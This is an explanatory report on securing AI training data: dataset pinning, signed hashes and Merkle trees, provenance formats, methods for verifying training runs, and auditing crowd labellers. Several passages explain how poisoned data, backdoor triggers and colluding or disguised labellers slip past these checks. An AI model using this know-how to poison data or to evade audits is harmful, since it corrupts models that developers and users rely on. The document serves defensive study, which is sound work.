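A developer who downloads a public dataset usually has no contract with its owner and identifies the dataset by an account name and a dataset name, which may point to different files later.

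The simplest way to change a dataset is to upload a new version. The owner, or someone who has stolen the owner's password, uploads altered files, and everyone who requests the latest version receives them. If the repository allows it, the owner can also move a version label such as "v1.0" to different files, so even a developer who requests that particular version receives the changed files.

Renaming an account creates another security risk because many scripts will still request the old name. The repository may forward those requests to the new name, but if it later lets a stranger register the old one, the scripts could start downloading the stranger's files. The same could happen when an owner deletes an account and the repository makes its name available again. This works much like buying an expired web domain, except that registering an account may cost nothing.

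An attacker can also give a repository a name that resembles a genuine one. In May 2026, the security company HiddenLayer found malware in a Hugging Face repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI*, the repository imitated a real OpenAI release and copied its description almost word for word. It showed more than 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours, but HiddenLayer believes the count was inflated. A high download count is therefore poor evidence that a repository is genuine.

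Removing a malicious repository may not stop the person behind it. In November, researchers at JFrog found a fake language model on Hugging Face that stole credentials. Five hours later, the same account had a new name and another malicious model, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day.

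Both cases involved malware in models, not altered training examples. But the attack on Hugging Face in July began with a malicious dataset, which exploited the company's processing software to run code on its servers. Altering a dataset to poison a model leaves no such code for a scanner to find.

### Pinning a version

Pinning a dataset means requesting one exact version every time. The strongest pin uses a hash of the contents. A version label is weaker because someone with enough access may be able to point it to different contents.

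| What happens | Does a pin to a content hash help? |
|---|---|
| The owner or an intruder uploads an altered version | Yes, until the developer upgrades |
| Somebody moves a version label to other files | Yes |
| A stranger takes over the old name | Yes, if the developer recorded the hash beforehand |
| The developer chooses a look-alike at the start | No |
| The dataset already contains poison | No |
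| The dataset is a list of web addresses | Only for the list, unless it also gives a hash for each file |

Pinning an earlier version protected users from the LiteLLM attack, while anyone who installed the latest version during those 40 minutes got the malicious one. LiteLLM's developers now also plan to wait before adopting new versions of the packages they use.

Waiting is probably less effective for datasets than for software. Malware acts as soon as it runs, and security companies watch for that. Poisoned data does nothing visible until someone trains a model on it, and perhaps not until a user enters the trigger. A week's delay would help if the owner of a stolen account noticed the theft, but few people are likely to find a small number of altered examples in that time.

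Pinning also depends on the vendor identifying each version, and Cesarano and Monperrus point out that a vendor can change how it cleans its data without announcing a new one. Tools such as DVC and lakeFS let the developer save a fixed copy of each delivery and train on that. Keeping a copy also helps if the owner deletes the dataset, since pinning does not keep the files online.

Pinning a dataset version also preserves its faults. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory identified 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a dataset of about five billion images and captions. Any project pinned to a version from before that discovery would continue to include this material until someone changed the pin.

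## Verifying the origin and integrity of data

The content hashes that developers use for pinning are the simplest tool for checking data. A signed hash shows who published a file and whether anyone has changed it since. Learning how the data was made requires a record of its history, which depends on many people writing down what they did. Proving which data went into a finished model is harder still, and so far researchers have done this only for small training runs or at great cost.

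### Hashes, manifests and signatures

Carlini and colleagues recommended that dataset maintainers use SHA-256, a hash function that computes a fingerprint of 64 hexadecimal digits for a file of any size. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same fingerprint.

A manifest lists each item in a dataset with its hash. Suppose a maintainer publishes a manifest for four photographs of road signs, and someone later replaces the third photograph on its host website. A developer then downloads all four and hashes them. The values below are invented and shortened to four digits.

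| Photograph | Hash in the manifest | Hash of the download | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3fa1 | 3fa1 | Keep |
| 2 | 9c07 | 9c07 | Keep |
| 3 | b52e | 71d8 | Discard |
| 4 | 08e6 | 08e6 | Keep |

The manifest needs to cover the labels too, because relabelling a stop sign as a speed-limit sign changes neither the picture nor its hash.

An attacker who can edit the manifest can replace b52e with 71d8. A digital signature prevents this. The maintainer signs the manifest with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, which stops being valid if a single digit of the manifest changes. The developer has to get the public key from somewhere other than the server that holds the data, because an attacker who controls that server can replace the manifest, the signature and the key together.

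Checking one photograph this way requires the whole manifest. For 400 million items, the hashes alone take up 12.8 GB. A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing the hashes in pairs until only one value, the root, is left. For four items, where ‖ means joining two values end to end:

*h*₁₂ = H(*h*₁ ‖ *h*₂)

*h*₃₄ = H(*h*₃ ‖ *h*₄)

root = H(*h*₁₂ ‖ *h*₃₄)

The maintainer signs only the root. To check photograph 3, the developer needs the photograph, the signed root and two other values, *h*₄ and *h*₁₂.

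| Step | Original photograph 3 | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Hash the photograph | b52e | 71d8 |
| Hash that together with *h*₄ (08e6) | 5e2b | c913 |
| Hash *h*₁₂ (d417) together with that | a6f0 | f47d |
| Compare with the signed root (a6f0) | Match | No match |

Each doubling of the dataset adds one value to the check. With 400 million items, a developer needs 29 values, totaling less than a kilobyte, in addition to the photograph and the root. An auditor can therefore check a few items against a signed root without receiving the rest of the dataset.

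### When a hash check works

A maintainer cannot secure an old dataset by hashing a fresh download, because if an attacker has already replaced some images, the new hashes will match the replacements. Carlini and colleagues published backup hashes only for datasets where they had the original data or something close to it.

Hashes help only if developers check them. Two older face datasets, PubFig and FaceScrub, came with hashes but no official download tool. Carlini and colleagues found that only one of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset could verify the hashes, and the PubFig script did so only if the user ran a separate program.

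A dishonest maintainer, or an intruder with the maintainer's key, could send one developer a poisoned dataset with a valid signature and everyone else a clean one. Carlini and colleagues suggest a public log like those that record website security certificates. If the maintainer must enter every manifest in a log that nobody can edit, developers can confirm that they all received the same one. The log would not help if the maintainer gave everyone the same poisoned dataset, but it would preserve the evidence.

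### Good data that fails the check

Rejecting every image whose hash has changed would discard most of an old image dataset. Carlini and colleagues had the CC-3M images as they were in 2018, and tried downloading them again from the same URLs in 2023. Of the 3.3 million original images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million still had the same hash. A developer who enforced the hashes would throw away 1.8 million available images, most of them probably harmless. Resizing, cropping or re-encoding an image changes its hash, as does replacing it with a sharper version.

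A perceptual hash summarises how a picture looks, so a resized copy gets the same value or a similar one. Using it would keep many of the 1.8 million pictures and still catch a crude replacement, such as an advertisement from a domain squatter. But attackers can alter a poisoned picture until its perceptual hash matches the original's, and Carlini and colleagues conclude that the method would not meaningfully prevent their attack. Some clean-label attacks change a picture so little that its perceptual hash might match without further alteration.

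Another option is to distribute the pictures themselves, as the YFCC100M dataset does, so that everyone gets the same files even if the original websites change. For LAION-5B, this would mean storing and sending several hundred terabytes, and the maintainer would take on the copyright and privacy problems that publishing a list of addresses avoids. These problems matter much less for data from a vendor, since the client already has the files and a contract that allows their use.

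A developer could also accept the pictures that match and examine the rest more closely. In CC-3M, this would reduce the pictures to examine from 2.9 million to 1.8 million, but an attacker's thousand pictures would still be hard to find among them.

General web text has no trusted original to compare with. A hash can show that a Common Crawl file has not changed since the crawler saved it, but the page may already have contained planted text. Carlini and colleagues mention the possibility of trusting a picture and caption only if the pair appears on many websites. An attacker would then have to control many sites, but the developer would lose every pair that appears on only one site.

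### Records of how data was made

To learn what happened before the first hash, a developer needs a record made at the time. For photograph 3, a useful record would list the web address and download date, the photographer, the licence, the account that labelled the picture, the version of the instructions the labeller followed, and every program that altered the file.

Such a record can solve part of the re-encoding problem. If a developer's software shrinks the photograph, it can sign a statement that file b52e became file 71d8, and the next team can accept the new hash. The NSA recommends this approach, in which developers store each altered item as a new entry and the person who makes each revision signs it. But if the motoring club that hosts the photograph re-encodes it without telling anyone, the next team has no statement to check.

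Several formats exist for recording this history, and they cover different parts of it.

| Format | What it records | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Datasheets and dataset cards | A dataset's contents, collection and known biases | Links to other datasets and to models |
| Data Provenance Standards | A dataset's source, history and permitted uses | Proof that the entries are true |
| C2PA content credentials | The origin and edits of one media file | Whether the content is true, and any label added later |
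| AI bills of materials | The components of an AI system | How one component was made from another |
| in-toto and SLSA | The steps that produced a piece of software, and how well protected they were | Products with many sources or an element of chance |

The Data Provenance Standards come from the Data & Trust Alliance, a group of large companies. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body, maintains the technical standard behind content credentials. A content credential is signed and bound to the file it describes, unlike an ordinary dataset card. It is most useful for photographs and videos from a known camera or publisher. A missing credential is little evidence that a picture is fake, because many genuine pictures have never had one.

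in-toto and SLSA come from software security. in-toto produces a signed statement for each step in building a program, and SLSA adds levels of assurance about how the build was done. Neither suits AI systems, Cesarano and Monperrus explain, because both assume that each product has one source and that repeating a step gives the same result. A set of road-sign pictures might combine photographs from a thousand websites with labels from forty workers, and training a model on it twice gives two different models.

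Signed build records move trust from the product to whoever signs the record, so an intruder who controls the signing system can produce valid records for a poisoned product. Cesarano and Monperrus count the LiteLLM compromise as one such case. A data vendor's delivery system, if compromised, could sign altered training examples in the same way.

### Missing and wrong records

*The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023) is the largest known public audit of AI training-data records. Legal and AI experts traced the sources, licences and lineage of 1,858 text datasets in 44 collections widely used for fine-tuning. They published the results in a searchable tool that can also generate a summary card for any selection of datasets. According to *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025), the audit documented problems with licences and attribution across widely used datasets,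 including missing and ambiguous records.

A wrong licence does not poison a model, but it suggests that somebody copied the dataset's record without checking it, so the creator's name may be just as unreliable. Such errors are more likely when a dataset has passed through several collections, because each compiler may copy the previous one's description.

Model records have similar gaps. A 2023 study by Jiang and colleagues, cited by Cesarano and Monperrus, found that provenance information on Hugging Face was often incomplete and rarely signed. The *Atlas* paper (February 2025), which proposes a system for recording how machine-learning models are made, listed an industry-wide standard for provenance tracking as future work. A year later, Cesarano and Monperrus found no agreed way for organisations to exchange signed claims about what went into a dataset or model.

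Records linking datasets to the models trained on them matter when somebody finds a fault in a dataset that others have already used. After the Stanford Internet Observatory found child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, it recommended that developers retire models trained on the dataset where feasible. Nobody could do this automatically, because no software connected the dataset to the models derived from it. Users of a poisoned dataset would have the same problem.

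Better formats alone will not fix this. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that developers may have licences that forbid disclosure, training methods they want to keep secret, and good reason to fear lawsuits. They suggest signed statements that reveal only a specific fact, such as that a model did not use a certain dataset, and expect that some disclosures will have to be compulsory.

### Checking a training run by repeating parts of it

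Even a perfect record of a dataset does not show that a developer trained on it. An auditor cannot confirm this by repeating the entire training run and comparing the hashes of the finished models, because small differences in the timing and rounding of calculations would produce a different model, and so a different hash, even if the developer had been honest.

In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) propose checking a training run one segment at a time. The developer gives the auditor the data, the code and copies of the model saved at regular points during training, called checkpoints. The auditor can then start from one checkpoint, train on the data the developer says came next, and see whether the result is close to the following checkpoint.

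A dishonest developer might try to construct a false history that leads to the same model. To prevent this, the developer has to derive the random seed *s* from the data:

*s* = H(H(*d*₁) ‖ H(*d*₂) ‖ … ‖ H(*dₐ*) ‖ *r*)

Here *d*₁ to *dₐ* are the training examples and *r* is a random number that the developer chooses. The seed determines the model's starting parameters and the order of the examples. Changing one character in one example changes the seed and therefore the whole run, so the developer cannot later invent a different dataset that fits the saved checkpoints.

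Repeating many pieces would take a lot of computation, so Choi and colleagues also use a test that takes less. They found that a model does unusually well on examples it has just seen, and that this advantage fades as training continues. The auditor compares the model's average error on held-out text with its error on a sample of the claimed training examples. If the advantage does not peak at the checkpoint right after those examples, the developer probably did not train on them at that point. With a sample of 1% of the data, the test adds about 1.3% to the computation needed for the training run.

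The researchers trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, and saved 18 checkpoints. They also tested public checkpoints of models with up to 1 billion parameters. The test that required less computation caught invented checkpoints and false claims that the developer had used certain data. It could not detect undisclosed extra data, because an auditor cannot test examples that nobody has disclosed. Repeating the affected segment of training revealed the extra data, even when it was only 5% of the data in that segment.

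That is still far more data than an attacker needs. Each piece contained about 490 million tokens, so 5% is roughly 25 million, about 60 times the 420,000 tokens in the 250 documents that planted a backdoor in later experiments. An auditor who repeated three of the 18 pieces at random would miss a single altered piece five times in six. Large additions cause a visible jump between checkpoints, which shows the auditor where to look, but small ones do not. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot yet detect inserted backdoors.

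The method also requires the auditor to see the data and the model, which many developers would refuse to allow. It does not work for reinforcement learning, because the model generates its own examples during training and nobody can hash them in advance.

### Trusted hardware

Some processors can run a program in an isolated area that even the computer's administrator cannot read or alter. The processor then signs a measurement, usually a hash, of the software it loaded, and the manufacturer's key confirms that the processor is genuine. An auditor can use the signed measurement to identify the training program without needing to see the data.

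The most widely available isolated areas are in ordinary processors, which are too slow to train a large model. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) therefore leaves the heavy calculations to unprotected graphics processors and has the isolated program recompute a random sample of the results. Newer NVIDIA hardware also protects the graphics processors and the connections between them, as *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains. However, according to Cesarano and Monperrus, nobody had such a system for training at the scale of the largest models as of April 2026.

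The signed measurement describes the software at launch. It identifies the data only if that software also hashes every file it reads and includes the hashes in its signed output. Akgül and colleagues write that trusted hardware alone cannot settle a dispute about which data a developer used. An auditor also has to trust the manufacturer, since a flaw in the chip could let an intruder forge the result.

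### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that they did a calculation correctly without revealing the private data they used. To prove how a model was trained, its developer first publishes commitments to the dataset and the model, which are short values that fix their contents, like the root of a Merkle tree. The developer then expresses the training calculation as a very large set of equations and proves that the committed data and model satisfy them.

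The auditor can check the arithmetic without redoing it. In sumcheck, a method that many of these systems use, the developer claims that a sum of 2ⁿ terms has a certain value. The auditor and developer then reduce this claim to a check at a single point in *n* short rounds. Because the auditor sends a random number in each round that the developer could not have predicted, a false claim almost never passes.

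Producing the proof requires the most computing resources. Graphics processors are built for 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, while some proofs use numbers about 256 bits long. The proof also has to account for every intermediate result. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that these results take up about 2.9 TB of memory for one fine-tuning step of a model with 7 billion parameters. The calculation fits on one graphics processor only because the software handles one layer of the model at a time.

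*zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a system, now called VeriLoRA, for proving LoRA fine-tuning, a method that needs little compute because it trains a small add-on and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. Xia and colleagues, who include one of VeriLoRA's developers, report that proving one step takes 122 to 249 seconds for models with 3 billion to 13 billion parameters, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. A fine-tuning run of 1,000 steps, which would normally take a few minutes, would need 34 to 69 hours of proving. If the same ratio held for pretraining, proving a one-month run on the same hardware would take more than 80 years.

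Other systems report lower costs, but they do not all prove the same thing.

- Akgül and colleagues report 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per fine-tuning step. Their system also ties the proof to a manifest of sources, licences and preprocessing steps, which makes it the closest match to what a buyer of data would want. However, Xia and colleagues list the size of the model as not reported, so the speed is hard to compare with VeriLoRA's.
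- *ZKPROV* (2025) links a model's answer to an authorised dataset and needs only 0.84 seconds. The researchers tested it on a model with 8 billion parameters and 800 training examples. The proof consists of about 10,000 equations, far too few to check every calculation in training such a model, so it must rely on a weaker link between the dataset and the model.
- Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, need 131 seconds for the main calculations in a model with 13 billion parameters. Despite its name, which is short for "proof of training", their system does not show which data the developer used. It proves how well a committed model scores on text that an auditor chooses afterwards.

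Proofs of full training are still limited to small models. Liang and colleagues cite Kaizen, a 2024 system that needs about 15 minutes to prove each training step of the image classifier VGG-11.

A valid proof of training, as *ZKBoost* (2026) defines it, shows that the developer knows some dataset that produces the model under the stated training method. It does not show where that dataset came from unless the commitment in the proof matches one that the data vendor has signed. Proofs of fine-tuning start from an existing model, so they do not cover a backdoor already present after pretraining.

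The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, which seems promising for investigating poisoning. The developer commits to a dataset and model, proves that the model was trained on that dataset, and later answers questions about them with further proofs. If researchers discovered a trigger phrase, an auditor could ask how many training examples contained it without seeing the dataset.

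### A perfect record of a false label

Whether any of these checks would detect an attack depends on where the attacker changes the data.

| Check | Web picture replaced after collection | Labels changed at the vendor before delivery | False label from the labeller | Undisclosed data added in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed manifest with hashes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Labels signed by each labeller | No | Yes, if the vendor does not hold the keys | No | No |
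| Repeating parts of the training | No | No | No | Only large amounts |
| Zero-knowledge proof of training | No | No | No | Yes, for the steps it covers |

If every labeller signed their own labels with a key that only they held, an employee at the labelling company could not change 1,500 of the labels in the finished file without invalidating the signatures. But labellers work through the company's website, and the simplest design is for the company to create and store their keys. The employee may then be able to sign the altered labels in the labellers' names.

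None of the checks detects a labeller who lies, since a signature is just as valid on false labels. A label can be wrong even when the record correctly lists the account, the time and the version of the instructions, and the developer can prove that the model was trained on exactly this data.

A record of which account supplied each label becomes useful once somebody notices a wrong label. If the account that supplied it labelled 500 pictures, the developer can find all 500 and have other people label them again. If an attacker used 40 accounts, the developer can use the record to find the other 39 only if it contains something they share, such as an internet address or a payment account.

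## Auditing labellers

Signed records cannot show whether a labeller told the truth, so a developer has to compare the labeller's answers with known answers or with other people's, or look at how the labeller works. These checks catch careless labellers fairly well, but they are much worse at catching someone who answers almost every item honestly and lies about a few chosen ones.

### Gold questions

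Gold questions are the most direct check, because the platform already knows the right answers. Suppose a labeller falsifies a random 3% of answers, the same share of labels that Dey and Islam changed when they repeated the FLIP attack. The chance of at least one wrong answer in 50 gold questions is

1 − 0.97⁵⁰ ≈ 78%

This overstates the protection, because honest labellers make mistakes too. Someone with an honest error rate of 5% has a 92% chance of getting at least one of the 50 gold questions wrong, so the platform has to tolerate a few wrong answers. If it bans everyone with six or more wrong answers, it bans about 4% of honest labellers and catches only about 20% of attackers who make the same honest mistakes and falsify another 3% of their answers. In a workforce of 1,000 with ten attackers, the platform would ban about 38 honest people and catch about two attackers. With 500 gold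 questions, it could catch about four in five attackers at a similar rate of wrongful bans, but it would have to pay for ten times as many labels it already knows.

Gold answers can also be wrong. If 2% of them are, a labeller who never makes a mistake still has a 64% chance of being marked wrong on at least one of 50 gold questions.

Gold questions can miss a labeller who lies about only one kind of item. Someone who labels damaged stop signs as speed limit signs, and everything else correctly, will pass any number of gold questions if none of them shows a damaged stop sign. Developers can write extra gold questions for the classes where a wrong label would do the most harm, but they have to guess what an attacker would target.

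Labellers who pool the questions they have seen can also work out which ones are gold. Suppose a platform has 200 gold questions, shows each labeller 50 of them and sends every ordinary item to three people. If 40 accounts pool their questions, a typical gold question appears about ten times, while an ordinary item appears at most three times. In *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, Checco, Bates and Demartini (2020) exploited the small size of the gold set by building a browser plug-in and a shared server that warn workers when a question is probably gold. They tested the system with data from a popular crowdsourcing platform, and it still worked when they randomised the gold questions or generated them automatically.

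Checco and colleagues report that workers who used the plug-in spent more time on gold questions without neglecting the others, so the overall quality of their work rose. This is reassuring about workers who mainly want to get paid, but an attacker would use the plug-in's warnings to decide when it was safe to submit false labels. A platform can defend itself by retiring each gold question after about three uses, but then it needs a steady supply of new ones.

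### Several labellers per item

As with rented accounts, a colluding group that makes up a share *q* of the labellers holds the majority on 3*q*² − 2*q*³ of the items if the platform assigns three people at random to each. With five per item, the share is

10*q*³ − 15*q*⁴ + 6*q*⁵

| Colluders' share of labellers | Majority with three per item | Majority with five per item |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
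| 10% | 2.8% | 0.9% |
| 20% | 10.4% | 5.8% |
| 30% | 21.6% | 16.3% |

The group would hold the majority on random items rather than ones it had chosen. If a group with 10% of the accounts wanted to mislabel 100 particular pictures, it would hold the majority on about three of them. It would do much better on a platform that lets workers pick items from a list, because its members could all pick the same pictures.

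Honest mistakes help the attacker, since any two wrong answers out of three are enough to decide the vote. If a question has two possible answers and honest labellers err 5% of the time, a vote among three labellers is wrong on 0.7% of items without colluders. If colluders hold 10% of the accounts and always give the wrong answer on the items they target, the vote is wrong on 5.7% of those items. With five labellers, that falls to 2.4%.

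Extra labels cost money, so some developers buy them only when the first labellers disagree. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes a first round in which two annotators labelled each item. Two more joined if the first two disagreed, and another two if fewer than three of the four agreed. If honest labellers never erred, a colluding group with 10% of the accounts would control about 1.2% of items under this scheme. It would control 2.8% if every item got three labels. The share is lower under the first scheme because a lone colluder who disagrees with an honest labeller brings in more people, most of them honest.

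The same project labelled each sentence of a language model's answer and gave the whole answer the strictest of those labels, so one sentence marked as contradicting the source made the whole answer count as unfaithful. This common rule gives an attacker more chances to get an answer marked unfaithful. If each sentence in a ten-sentence answer went to a different set of three labellers, a group with 10% of the accounts would have about a 25% chance of controlling the label of at least one sentence.

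*Minority Reports* (2025) proposes saving money by cancelling already assigned labels that are probably redundant. If two colluders answer first and agree, the cancelled label could be the honest labeller's.

### Weighting labellers by accuracy

A majority vote gives equal weight to careful and careless labellers. In 1979, Dawid and Skene proposed a way to estimate each labeller's error rates and the true labels together, without knowing any of the true labels. Developers still use this method, and the hallucination project, for example, used it after the first round to remove several poor annotators.

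*Attack under Disguise* (Miao, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes the version for questions with two possible answers, 1 and 0. Each labeller *k* has two accuracies: α*ₖ*, the chance of answering 1 when the truth is 1, and β*ₖ*, the chance of answering 0 when the truth is 0. The method starts with rough guesses for both, then alternates between two steps.

The first step calculates, for each item, the probability ω that its true label is 1:

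ω = *pA* / (*pA* + (1 − *p*)*B*)

Here *p* is the share of all items whose true label is 1, *A* is the probability of the answers the item received if its true label is 1, and *B* is the probability of those answers if its true label is 0.

The second step uses these probabilities to estimate each labeller's accuracy again:

α*ₖ* = Σ ω*xₖ* / Σ ω

Here *xₖ* is the labeller's answer, and the sums run over the items that person labelled. The formula for β*ₖ* is the same, but with 1 − ω in place of ω and 1 − *xₖ* in place of *xₖ*. *p* becomes the average of ω over all items. The two steps repeat until the numbers stop changing. Items with ω above 0.5 get the label 1, and the others get 0.

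Suppose a labeller who is right 90% of the time calls a sign a stop sign, and two who are right 60% of the time call it a speed limit sign. If both kinds of sign are equally common, then

*A* = 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144

*B* = 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036

ω = 0.144 / (0.144 + 0.036) = 0.8

A majority vote would have chosen "speed limit", but the Dawid–Skene method gives "stop" an 80% probability. When it next updates its accuracy estimates, it credits the first labeller with 0.8 of a correct answer on this sign and the other two with 0.2 each.

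### When a good record helps the attacker

This method relies on each labeller being about equally reliable on every item. Suppose two colluders answer honestly almost everywhere and earn an estimated accuracy of 0.95 each. On the one sign they care about, both give the false answer, while an honest labeller with an accuracy of 0.9 gives the true one. The method then gives the false label a probability of about 98%. It also counts the colluders' answers as correct and the honest labeller's answer as a mistake.

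Adding more labellers may not help. If three honest people, each with an accuracy of 0.8, label the sign correctly and the two colluders give it the false label, a majority vote gives the right answer. But the Dawid–Skene method gives the false label a probability of about 85%, because the colluders' better records give their two votes more weight than the three honest ones.

Miao and colleagues turned this weakness into an attack. The attacker chooses the malicious workers' labels to maximise

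(items whose final label changes) + λ × (sum of the malicious workers' estimated accuracies)

where λ sets how much the disguise matters. The malicious workers therefore agree with everyone else on clear-cut items and save their false answers for close calls.

The researchers added simulated malicious workers to three real datasets. In one, 64 people had judged whether the smiles in 2,134 photographs were genuine. Two malicious workers who labelled 250 photographs each changed the final label on more than 10% of all the photographs. Honest workers had labelled about 277 each, so the attackers' number of labels would not have stood out. When 27% of the workers were malicious, nearly half the final labels changed. In a dataset of tweets with 20 labels each, the same share of attackers changed only about 2%.

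Workers who contradicted everyone else on every item had little effect, because the aggregation method estimated their accuracy as low. The disguised attack assumes that the attacker knows the method and has seen every honest label, which would be unusual on a commercial platform. But it still did better than the simpler strategies when the attacker had seen the honest labels for only 30% of the items.

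In *Crowdsourcing Under Data Poisoning Attacks*, Tahmasebian, Xiong and colleagues (2020) note that counting the labels an attack changes can overstate its success, because some changes correct existing mistakes. They instead measured accuracy against the true answers, comparing eight ways of combining labels. When attackers gave wrong answers everywhere, Dawid–Skene was one of the two most resistant methods, but accuracy collapsed once attackers made up 40–50% of the workers.

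The result was very different when attackers lied about only 10% or 20% of the items and answered the rest truthfully. Dawid–Skene and a related method called BCC then did worst on the targeted items. Because most of the attackers' answers were correct, overall accuracy rose as more of them joined, and a client who checked only that figure would think the labels had improved.

LAA-S, a neural network that infers the label from all the answers without explicitly scoring each worker, was the most resistant to targeted attacks. Its overall accuracy under these attacks was lower than that of some other methods, so a developer who used it would give up some quality for security. Tahmasebian and colleagues also suggest adding known true answers from earlier tasks to the estimate. This would probably help only if those answers include the kind of item the attacker is targeting, a limitation gold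 questions share.

### Numbers and reputations

Numeric labels have a similar problem. Many systems give more weight to workers whose answers are usually close to the consensus. Fang, Sun and colleagues (2021) attacked two such systems in *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems*. In one of their datasets, 38 workers had rated the emotion in 700 short texts from −100 to 100, with ten ratings per text. With 10% malicious workers, the average squared error on the targeted texts reached 93.69 under a system called CRH, which corresponds to a typical shift of about 9.7 points on the 200-point scale. Every false rating stayed between the lowest and highest honest ratings for that text, so a filter for extreme values would not have found it.

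Fang and colleagues propose two defences and report that both substantially reduced the error. The first divides the workers on an item into groups, takes a weighted average within each group and uses the median of those averages. If ten workers form five pairs, two malicious workers can spoil at most two of the five averages, but three could spoil a majority. The second defence estimates how strongly each worker influences the results and removes those who look malicious.

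*RDPP-TD* (2025) describes a scheme for collecting readings from people's phones, in which workers with better reputations get more weight. It reports a 90.5% improvement in accuracy over CRH against colluding workers. The weighting worked less well when the colluders had high reputations, so the full scheme also screens workers. Using reputation makes an attack take more time and effort, but a patient attacker can still earn a good reputation by doing honest work, which the platform pays for.

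### Finding colluding groups

An auditor can also look for suspicious patterns in who agrees with whom. The usual measure for two labellers is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement one would expect by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa's correction for chance agreement matters when one label is much more common than the others. Suppose 95% of comments in a dataset are harmless. A labeller who clicks "harmless" every time will agree with a careful colleague on 95% of them, but chance agreement is also 95%, so kappa is zero.

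Kappa is less useful against someone who lies selectively. Suppose 50 of 1,000 comments are harmful, and a malicious labeller marks ten of those as harmless and labels everything else correctly. Agreement with a perfect labeller is 99% and kappa is 0.88, which most auditors would consider very good, yet the labeller has hidden a fifth of the harmful comments. Calculating agreement separately for each class would reveal this, as long as the auditor has reliable labels to compare with.

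Shared mistakes are better evidence of collusion than shared correct answers. If two labellers choose among ten labels and each independently errs on 5% of items, with mistakes spread evenly across the wrong labels, they should give the same wrong answer about once in 3,600 items. Ten identical mistakes would be very suspicious, though they could also mean that both labellers had copied from the same chatbot.

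Random assignment makes collusion harder, but also harder to detect. If 1,000 people label 100,000 items with three labels per item, each person labels 300 items, and any two people share an average of 0.6 items, far too few to compare their mistakes. The platform could give everyone a common set of items, but labellers who compare notes would recognise it, as they would a small set of gold questions. *Minority Reports* mentions an earlier method that looks for workers who repeatedly disagree with others and removes them after the work is finished. This method would find little evidence against colluders who agree with the majority on most items.

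*Detecting Collusion in Peer Review* (2026) combines several statistical tests to find reviewers who collude to promote one another's papers or mark down competing ones. The combination needed a group of about 20 colluders for near-perfect detection, while single tests generally needed about 50. Two or three colluding labellers can be enough to decide the label of a targeted item, far fewer than these tests need for near-perfect detection. Labellers make far more judgements than reviewers do, which should help an auditor, but only where the suspects have labelled the same items.

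### Behaviour and identity checks

Platforms can also monitor how people work, including how long they spend on each item, how they move the mouse and whether they paste text. Pei and Yue (2022) presented both a quality-control method based on detailed behavioural signals like these and a program that automatically answers attention checks, which are simple questions meant to show that somebody is reading. Behavioural signals are most useful against labellers who rush. A malicious labeller has good reason to look carefully at each item, and may seem unusually diligent.

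Identity checks make a Sybil attack more expensive because each account needs a different person's documents. A check at sign-up does little against rented accounts, because a willing owner can pass it and then hand over the login.

Repeated checks, such as a face scan at the start of each week, would make renting accounts harder but would also lock out more honest workers. If each weekly scan independently had a 1% chance of wrongly rejecting a worker, about 41% of honest workers would be rejected at least once a year. In practice, the errors would probably be concentrated among certain workers, such as those with poor cameras, so fewer people would be affected but some could lose access repeatedly.

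Workers also bear the risk if somebody steals the data, as Lapsus$ claimed to have done with identity documents at Mercor. Workers cannot replace their faces as they would a stolen password. Platforms can reduce this risk by deleting documents after checking them, but they then have less evidence for investigating a suspicious group of accounts.

### Detecting AI-written answers

How useful an AI detector is depends on what share of workers use AI. Suppose a detector catches 80% of the workers who use AI and wrongly flags 5% of those who don't.

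| Workers using AI, out of 1,000 | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 64 | 46 | 42% |
| 400 | 320 | 30 | 9% |
| 800 | 640 | 10 | 2% |

The first row uses the 8% of participants that Xu and Malkin flagged on Prolific as the rate of AI use. At that rate, nearly half the accusations would be false, so a flag alone would be a poor reason to withhold someone's pay. A smaller share would be false on a platform where most people used AI, but banning everyone flagged would leave few workers.

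Text detectors also don't help when labellers answer by clicking an option. A developer could instead include gold questions that popular chatbots get wrong, and look for labellers who repeatedly give the chatbots' answers. This would stop working when the chatbots improved, so the developer would have to keep testing the questions on them.

A labeller who is wrongly rejected, as in the mistaken bans at Scale AI, can lose pay for finished work and access to the account. A fairer procedure would be to pause new assignments, pay for completed work and have a person review the evidence before closing the account. Letting labellers appeal also helps the developer, because an appeal can reveal a gold question whose recorded answer is wrong. But explaining a rejection may show an attacker which questions were gold, so the platform should retire any question it discusses.

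### When disagreement is legitimate

All these methods treat disagreement as a possible sign of error, but many questions do not have a single right answer. Eight labellers might consider a joke harmless while two from the group it mocks find it insulting. Dawid–Skene assumes one of the answers is true. If the same two people disagree with the others on many such jokes, the method will give them low accuracy estimates and their answers less weight. A developer who then removes these two labellers will have a dataset that looks more consistent but no longer shows how the jokes affect the people they are about.

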